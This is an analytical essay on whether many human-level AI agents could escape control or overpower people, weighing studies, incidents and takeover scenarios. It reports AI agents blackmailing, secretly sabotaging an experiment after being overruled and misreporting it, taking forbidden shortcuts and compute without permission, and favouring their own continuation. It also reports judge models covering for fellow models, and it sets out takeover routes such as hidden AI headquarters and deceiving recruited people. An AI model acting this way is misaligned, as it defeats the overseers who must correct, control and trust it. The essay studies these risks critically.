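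That rate is weak evidence of how often agents would do this at work. Uuk and colleagues note that the scenarios gave the model no way to keep its goal except a harmful act, so the models may have treated the situation as a puzzle with one solution. Some also justified their actions by the company's interests rather than their own survival. The study did show that a model can choose blackmail without being told to.

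In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic considered whether rewards in training had encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When it had tools and faced a crisis, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. It behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by further training the model on documents about the company's principles for it and on stories about admirable AI systems.

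If this explanation is right, a harmful aim can come from imitation, without a misguided reward or any calculation about the value of power. The study would then support instrumental convergence less than it first appeared to. But the explanation comes from the company that made the model, and it covers only blackmail in one set of scenarios. It doesn't account for the cheating in OpenAI's tests.

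Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. *From 8B to Frontier*, which tested 22 models from nine developers, found that OpenAI's latest models had also largely stopped such behaviour. But good results on a familiar test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training, in situations very different from those scenarios. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%.

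### What newer models did

Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for new ways agents might go wrong. In one scenario, an agent at a fictional AI company has objected to an experiment that would weaken a model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader has overruled the agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run, it arranged for the training to have no effect and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions.

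Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorised action once. The other ten models concealed nothing in 200 runs, though all of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment and told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, so it could behave differently elsewhere. The agents appear to have acted on a moral objection, as many human terrorists believe they are doing, and none sought money or power. Giving an agent strong moral views therefore doesn't by itself make it safe.

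Tests that resemble everyday work find much lower rates. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten recent models on seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud-computing credits from another team without asking the finance department. In most versions, the rules forbade the shortcut. The models used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used it.

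The researchers varied the tasks to see what led agents to take the shortcut. When they blocked the official procedure, use of the shortcut rose from 4 to 37 runs out of 210. Telling the agent that the task was critical made no difference. Agents used the shortcut less when the rules allowed it but it no longer helped with the task. Agents that took the shortcut had usually tried the official procedure first. This looks more like determination to finish the job than a general appetite for resources, and it fits the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face after concluding that their task was impossible.

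*SysAdmin* (2026) found a similarly low rate among seven leading models doing system administration. An AI judge detected power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks, and people who checked 51 of the flagged cases agreed with it on 40. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a bias rate above 40% in most of the models it tested, but this rate is not directly comparable because it measures how models argued rather than how they acted. Each model considered the same replacement decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible successor. Biased models exaggerated the drawbacks of switching when they would be replaced and dismissed those drawbacks when they would be the replacement. Many human employees would probably argue the same way, but few of them would sabotage a successor.

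None of these tests included people, so they can't show whether agents have weaker scruples than employees under the same pressure. The offences in the everyday tasks were also minor, so an agent that borrows another team's credits might still refuse to hurt anyone, just as most people who cheat on their expenses would.

### How good is the evidence?

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would carry over to the real world. They called the evidence for a property "weakly plausible" if it pointed towards the risk but had important flaws, and "speculative" if it was very poor or contradictory.

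| Property | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal) | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

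The reviewers' overall verdict on loss of control is also "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that the probability is low. No study had high external validity, meaning good grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the experiment. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties can, because responsible researchers won't let an agent actually escape or hurt people. The evidence was weak even though the reviewers favoured influential studies, which probably tilted their sample towards striking results.

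The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and its finding on situational awareness already looks out of date, since Huang and colleagues later found that most of the models they tested were good at recognising that somebody was monitoring them. The review's finding was also fragile, because Uuk and colleagues calculate that a more lenient assessor would have reached the opposite conclusion. Unlike the experiments in the review, the attack on Hugging Face happened in the real world, but it is a single case and concerns reward hacking much more than self-preservation.

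### A million people and a million copies

Even if an agent were as unlikely as an ordinary person to do serious harm, agents and people could still pose very different risks, because malice varies from person to person, whereas copies of a model share their dispositions. If each of a million people independently had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming an attacker, there would be one attacker on average. About 37% of such populations would have no attackers, and only about one in nine million would have ten or more.

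Suppose that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of a hidden fault that makes every copy attack, and that a million copies are running. The average is again one attacker, but there would almost always be none and, very rarely, a million at once. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from the average, is about 1 for the people and about 1,000 for the copies. A police force that could easily deal with one attacker at a time could not stop a million at once.

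It is also an advantage that copies of a model share the same faults. A developer that finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them and can retrain or withdraw the model, which nobody can do with a population of people. The advantage is smaller if the fault appears only in rare situations that testers don't think of.

It is also smaller if the developer relies on related models to find the fault. Lynch and colleagues asked AI judges to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an order on moral grounds, for which the correct label was "non-compliant". When the instructions said that the label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, five Claude models gave the wrong label between 62% and 86% of the time, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other companies. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74% to 3% when the instructions reversed the consequence.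 The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to approve of, so other companies' models may have biases that this test did not measure. Still, a monitor that shares an agent's values may cover for it without any agreement between them.

### Why copies don't all act alike

The all-or-nothing example exaggerates how similar copies are. Models choose their words partly at random, and each copy has its own instructions, user and history. In 20 runs of the same experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged it 11 times, openly interfered eight times and complied once. Prompts can also change behaviour a great deal. In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official procedure for the two Gemini models, which then took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to four.

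A fault may therefore give copies a tendency to attack that only some of them act on. The table shows how this changes the worst case among a million copies. The average is still one attacker in every row.

| Share of copies that attack if the model has the fault | Chance that the model has the fault | Attackers if it does |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
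| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | Certain | 1 on average |

The more an attack depends on a copy's particular circumstances, the closer the risk comes to that of a human population. But copies can also share circumstances that make them act alike. A developer may give all of them the same new instruction, or one copy may send a message that reaches the rest. People respond to common influences too, as the killers in Rwanda did to propaganda and orders. Nearly all the agents on OpenAI's message board ran on the same model, yet about 700 of some 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face and the others did not.

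## Could many human-level agents do more harm than people can?

If a shared fault made many copies of a model attack together, the harm would depend partly on their number. In the 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that there could be enough copies to defeat humanity even if none was cleverer than a capable person. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly confining everyone. He considers only whether AI systems could do this, not why they might want to.

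Karnofsky compares the copies to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They would be a serious threat even though they could never come to Earth. The comparison depends on the population being huge, and his estimate of its size comes from a short calculation.

### How many copies could there be?

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies. With as much computation as the training took, it could run this many copies for a year:

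copies for a year = training compute / (compute per second per copy × seconds in a year)

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. A year has about 31.5 million seconds.

Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need. He imagined that around 2036 somebody would train the first system able to do anything a person can do by working remotely from a computer. Training would take 10^30 operations, and each copy would then need 10^14 operations per second:

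10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million

That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

No developer is known to have trained a model on anything like that scale. The largest published estimates for an actual model are near 5 × 10^26 operations, which gives:

5 × 10^26 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 160,000

That is roughly as many copies as one very large technology company has employees. The number is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's only because it assumes 2,000 times less computation for training. Karnofsky assumed ten times as much as Cotra's report expected to be available in 2036. If developers reach human level with less computation than he assumed, they will start with fewer copies.

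The amount of computation each copy needs matters just as much. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second is a tenth of the report's central estimate, but it could still be too high. To produce a token, a language model needs roughly two operations for each parameter (a number in its weights) it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs about 10^13 operations per second. The table shows how the number of copies changes with both assumptions.

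| Training compute | 10^13 operations per second per copy | 10^14 | 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| 10^29 operations | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 10^30 operations | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |

More copies could run at once than the formula gives, because training usually takes less than a year. If the 5 × 10^26 training operations took 100 days, the same chips could run about 580,000 copies at 10^14 operations per second each, for as long as the chips stayed on.

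Karnofsky regards the first copies as only a starting point. They could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions of them. A population of 160,000 would have to double 11 times to reach his 320 million. Each doubling would require twice as many chips or twice the efficiency, and other customers already use most of the world's chips.

### Would the copies fit in memory?

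Counting only operations can overstate how many copies of a model can run, because each copy also has to fit in the chips' memory. José Luis Ricón, who wrote the Nintil essay, used GPT-3 as an example, an OpenAI model from 2020 that supposedly took 1,024 chips 34 days to train. He calculated that those chips could perform enough operations to run about 125,000 copies. But each copy takes up 350 gigabytes and each chip holds at most 32, so the chips together have room for only about 90. Ricón was willing to allow 100 times as many for future gains in efficiency, but that would still be only about 9,000 copies, far fewer than several hundred million.

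Ricón's count is probably much too low. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a group of chips can load the weights once and use them to run many copies at the same time. Companies routinely serve customers this way. Each extra copy needs only enough memory for the record of its own task. That record can be long for an agent that has worked for days, so memory still limits the number of copies, but less than Ricón assumed.

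### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful AI model could later run "millions of instances" of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the projected size of computer clusters by about 2027. Anthropic reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once in 2026, far below the numbers that make the comparison with another planet so alarming. That figure doesn't refute his forecast, because a company may run fewer agents than its chips allow when it has limited work for them and needs chips for other purposes.

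Also, Amodei's figures are for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, not for human-level agents. He compares a large group of these systems to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

The faster each copy runs, the fewer copies a given set of chips can run. A copy that works ten times as fast needs about ten times as many operations per second, so chips that could run 160,000 copies at human speed could run only about 16,000 at ten times that speed. If one copy at human speed needs 10^14 operations per second, a million copies at ten times human speed would need 10^21. Chips that perform 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days average only about a seventeenth of that rate.

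*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, an online post, argues that a model of roughly human ability could kill everyone if it took over its servers and ran many fast copies of itself. A commenter objects that such a system would already be a superintelligence, equivalent to all of humanity with perfect coordination. The first human-level systems might instead run fifty times slower than a person.

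Such slow systems now look unlikely, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But the commenter is right that an argument about human-level agents can't assume unlimited speed. A thousand copies working at human speed are a large team, but no government has ever faced a thousand agents that each do a year's work in a few days.

### What copying adds

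Copying an AI agent avoids the years of learning that human attackers need. If Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, he drew on about two decades of professional experience, and training someone else to his level would have taken almost as long. Every copy of a model starts with the model's skills, and if one copy learns something new, it can send what it learned to the others in a file.

Agents also don't need sleep, and they don't lose interest in the way people do. At human speed, an agent that never stopped could do 2,000 hours of work, about a working year, in 83 days. At ten times human speed it would need just over eight days. It would still have to wait for other people and for physical events, which no amount of speed can shorten. If w is the share of a project that consists of waiting and s is how many times faster the agent does the rest, then:

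time taken / original time = w + (1 − w) / s

If a tenth of a project is spent waiting, an agent working at ten times human speed finishes 5.3 times as fast as a person, and one working at 100 times human speed finishes 9.2 times as fast. If half the project is waiting, no agent can finish twice as fast as a person. Attacks on software gain the most from speed because they involve little waiting. A spy like Aldrich Ames would gain much less, since he would still have to wait for his colleagues to do something worth reporting.

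Copies of an agent may trust one another more easily than human conspirators do. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* suggests that minds with identical values might be extraordinarily good at coordinating. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board are partial evidence for this, because none of them told a person what was going on. But they needed vetoes and signatures to deal with one another. Copies with the same values can still have competing interests if each has its own task to finish.

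Copies of an agent would need organising even if all of them were willing to work together. Among 160,000 copies there are about 12.8 billion possible pairs, so most pairs could never exchange a message, and each copy can keep only a limited amount of text in its context window. Ricón suggests that a company like Google is held back because each employee can do only a few jobs well, staff need meetings to agree on anything, and some of them leave. He thinks that a Google whose employees communicated by telepathy, remembered as much as they liked and thought 100 times faster could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time. Agents can exchange notes quickly, but they have nothing like telepathy, and some of the notes on OpenAI's board were wrong.

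One critic of Karnofsky's scenario doubts that anybody could quickly find useful work for hundreds of millions of new workers. A manager who suddenly acquired a million staff would have to write job descriptions and set up a chain of command. The work of watching over a city is fairly easy to divide up, but people in an investment bank have to do things in the right order and deal with customers consistently. New products also need prototypes, trials and official approval. The critic still thinks an AI takeover is plausible, and doesn't think it would require so many workers.

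*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats it as an open question whether groups of agents can achieve more than the sum of their members' abilities. Human institutions have norms, follow precedents and settle conflicts, which lets a group achieve more than its members could by working side by side. The agents on OpenAI's board had begun to develop such rules, but their group lasted less than a week.

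### When more copies don't help

A large group of people can correct some of its members' mistakes because they don't all make the same ones. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a plan will work, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the voters are instead 101 copies of one model that always reach the same judgement, each with the same 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

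A majority vote among many agents can be less accurate than a single agent. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 independent voters is right about 2% of the time. If the model does no better than guessing, as in METR's test of plans for getting past Anthropic's oversight, asking more copies doesn't help.

Copies of an agent therefore help most when they can divide up the work and check the result, such as when each searches a different part of a program for flaws. They help much less when the operation depends on a single judgement, such as whether a target is suspicious. An operator could mix models from several companies to get more varied judgements, though models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

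### Ricón's case without superintelligence

Ricón broadly agrees with Karnofsky's conclusion, but doesn't think it depends on a large population. He believes a single system could be dangerous enough if it had speed, memory and skill at planning.

Ricón wrote his essay because he found the usual scenarios hard to believe. Many of them rely on advanced nanotechnology, on a system that repeatedly redesigns itself to become more intelligent, or on the power to talk anyone into anything. Ricón assumes none of these is possible. The system he imagines manipulates people no better than the most skilled con artist, and it makes no scientific discovery that gives it radically new powers. It can do any mental task that some living person can do, but 100 times faster. It also has an excellent memory and plans better than any human. He further assumes that every safety measure has failed and that the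 system has the explicit aim of making Earth uninhabitable.

Under these assumptions, the system could still break into computers, steal, pose as a person and hire people over the internet. Investigators would recognize each step, but they might not be able to keep up with many complicated plans at once. Ricón quotes the writer Gwern, who points out that small advantages can decide a contest. A horse may win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who does 1% better each year than everyone else can make a fortune.

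This is a good reply to people who dismiss all the dangers of AI as science fiction. But without its extra speed and better planning, Ricón's system would be about as dangerous as a well-informed criminal organisation.

Ricón was less worried about the models that existed in 2022. He thought developers could most likely make systems like GPT-3 larger without danger, partly because he saw no reason ordinary training would give a model a concept of itself as something in training. That reason looks weaker now that many models can recognise when somebody is testing or monitoring them.

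Many sceptics direct their arguments at superintelligence, which neither Karnofsky nor Ricón relies on. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 lines of argument about existential risk from AI. Ten speakers argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, but only two relied on physical and infrastructure limits. Those limits are a more serious problem for many human-level agents.

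### Could people switch off the data centres?

Agents need chips and electricity, and people control both. Ricón points out that a large model can't run on an ordinary personal computer or a household device. An agent would have to get into a large data centre to copy itself, and a handful of well-protected cloud companies run most of these. He argues that the millions of insecure home computers don't matter much if those companies keep intruders out.

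Carl Shulman, a researcher who reviewed the essay, thought this too optimistic. He argued that spreading a model over several sites is more practical than Ricón believed, and that agents might use a large part of a data centre without its owner noticing. Another reviewer pointed Ricón to a simulation of training large models over the internet. Training in the simulation took only about 3.5 times as long when the chips were divided among eight cities on three continents.

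Karnofsky replies that agents would need only a few safe places, which he calls "AI headquarters", and would not have to protect every server. Human allies might own such a site for them, or agents might keep using a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. A fairly small site could house a huge number of agents. The critic of his scenario thinks governments might build the headquarters themselves. If the United States and China raced to develop human-level AI, each might move its research to secret, fortified sites with their own power supplies. Those sites would also be hard to shut down from outside.

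The break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 supports part of this reply, because agents used the company's computers without permission for days. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". But holding out against people who are searching for the agents is much harder than hiding when nobody is looking, and METR judged in early 2026 that a large rogue deployment could not yet hold out in this way.

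A shutdown can also harm the people who order it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends that societies prepare for the damage they would do to themselves by restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure in an emergency. A company can easily switch off a research cluster. But if a data centre also handles hospital records and bank payments, officials may hesitate for hours, and fast agents could use that time. Backups and separate systems for essential services would make a quick shutdown easier.

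### Who would do the physical work?

A human-level agent trained with 5 × 10^26 operations could have almost as many copies as there were killers in the Rwandan genocide. But software alone can't do what those killers did, because they had bodies, and most of them used simple weapons.

Karnofsky and Amodei both reply that agents could act by recruiting people, operating machines remotely or paying for services. Amodei says an AI system could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and notes that people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. Ordinary crime supports the latter point, since some fraudsters never meet their victims or the people who move their money.

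However, recruiting people creates a risk that someone will report the plot. Suppose an agent openly asks 1,000 people to help with a crime, and ten agree. If each of the other 990 has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.995^990, or less than 1%. Asking more people makes a report even more likely. If the request looks like an ordinary job and only one person in 10,000 reports it, the chance of avoiding any report is about 91%. An agent would therefore do much better to deceive people about the purpose of their work than to recruit them openly.

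Deception has limits too. Ricón imagines an agent that secretly runs a company and hires staff who think they are working for a reclusive founder. He expects the employees to talk about their jobs and wonder how so few people get so much done. Unwitting helpers also can't make sensible decisions about a plan they don't know exists.

Persuasion also depends on the audience. Ricón observes that Hitler gained power by appealing to a national humiliation that many Germans already felt, and that no speaker could have united them behind an arbitrary cause. An agent could more easily use an existing grievance than create a new one. Using one would be dangerous, but the agent would then depend on people with their own aims.

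Robots could eventually do much of this work, but Ricón doubts that anyone can design good ones without trial and error and experts on site. So for now, agents depend on people to carry out most physical harm, although they can do a lot of damage through machines already connected to the internet.

### Who would be on the other side?

An attacking population of agents would face police, soldiers, engineers and other AI systems. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about new weapons. But he doesn't think a balance of power would protect people if AI systems in general had different goals from people and were willing to work together against them. In that case, the defenders' own AI systems would join the attack.

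This reply depends heavily on his assumption that AI systems everywhere would take the same side. Suppose there are ten million copies and 1% of them turn hostile. If the other 9.9 million stay loyal, they can help people look for the 100,000 hostile ones. But people have no AI systems they can trust if all ten million share the same hidden fault. The more faults AI systems have in common, both within one company and across several, the closer we are to the second case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all came from OpenAI, so the attack is weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would cooperate.

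Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which most rebels avoid hopeless attacks but join quickly once they see a chance of winning. If agents behaved like this, a long quiet period would be poor evidence of safety. The July agents, however, attacked at the first opportunity and left plenty of evidence. Defenders could learn a lot from such failures if agents remain careless for some time before they become patient.

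Ricón is more hopeful about defence. He argues that the outcome of a conflict with AI isn't fixed in advance, and that specialised AI systems for finding flaws in software could make an attack much harder. One of his reviewers, Ivan Vendrov, compared this to dealing with unsafe self-driving cars by building taller barriers beside the highway. Ricón agreed that it's usually easier to make a system safe than to protect the whole world from it. But somebody may build an unsafe system anyway, and then these defences will matter.

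### Could agents survive without people?

Ricón expects that a hostile system would not begin with a plague or a nuclear war, because agents would at first need people to keep their computers running. It would first need a power base that didn't depend on people, including factories and robots that could maintain themselves. Building this would take years and be difficult to hide.

This dependence is a strong reason to doubt that human-level agents that want to survive would soon try to exterminate humanity. But an agent might not care about surviving. Andreas Lubitz meant to die, and Ricón's imaginary system, which wants to make Earth uninhabitable, would not need to survive once it had succeeded. It would still need to be capable of that much damage, and it would lose its computers if it brought down the power grid before it finished.

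Agents that do want to survive could still harm people while depending on them. A criminal gang relies on farmers and electricians while committing crimes. Agents could steal, extort money or gain influence over a government while people kept the power stations running. One commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* suggests that an AI system would need to damage society only enough to stop people from interfering with it. The need for human workers makes extinction less likely, but it doesn't clearly limit these lesser harms.

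### Would institutions slow everything down?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the view of AI behind most of these scenarios. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue for seeing AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, rather than as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

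In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and businesses. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in a laboratory doesn't change the whole economy at once. They expect the largest effects to take decades. Even with far more advanced AI, they think control would remain mainly with people and organisations, and supervising AI would become a larger part of many jobs. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from damage.

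If they are right, agents will not soon control the factories, robots and weapons in Karnofsky's scenario, and companies will have time to find faults while agents have limited access. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine developed standards and regulators that manage their hazards. But it adds that safeguards can improve and still fall behind if AI's capabilities grow faster.

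*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out arguments on both sides of the dispute over how fast AI will spread. Regulation, legal liability, reorganisation and public opposition cause delays. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and very capable systems might learn on the job and so solve the problems that usually slow adoption. The ChatGPT figure shows how quickly people will try a free website, which is weak evidence of how soon a hospital or an army would let an agent make decisions.

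Narayanan allows for exceptions to his view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he gave in July, Narayanan (2026) defended it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems starting to improve themselves in a rapid cycle. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he calls threats to humanity's existence one of several "valid things to worry about", but insists that many bottlenecks stand between greater capability and such effects.

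Kapoor and Narayanan's latest long statement, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), came after the attack on Hugging Face. It presents their position as a middle ground between people who work on cybersecurity and people who work on AI safety. They don't dismiss the attack, and they mention other incidents that came to light in September, in which OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki website to communicate despite restrictions and had attacked a software repository in an attempt to upload malicious software.

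These incidents reveal a gap in the argument from slow adoption. The agents were in tests inside the company that made them, and they could cause trouble outside it without any hospital or factory adopting them. Criminals also don't wait for regulators to approve a product before using it. Slow adoption limits the harm agents could do in responsible positions, but it does much less to limit harm from agents that somebody runs on rented computers.

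Karnofsky sees a danger even in the cautious policy of keeping human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computing power, because any agent that got loose could use the rest and would have few rivals. But most of that computing power would be busy with other work, and its owners would notice if that work stopped. An agent that wanted to rent chips honestly would need money, and in the test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to earn any.
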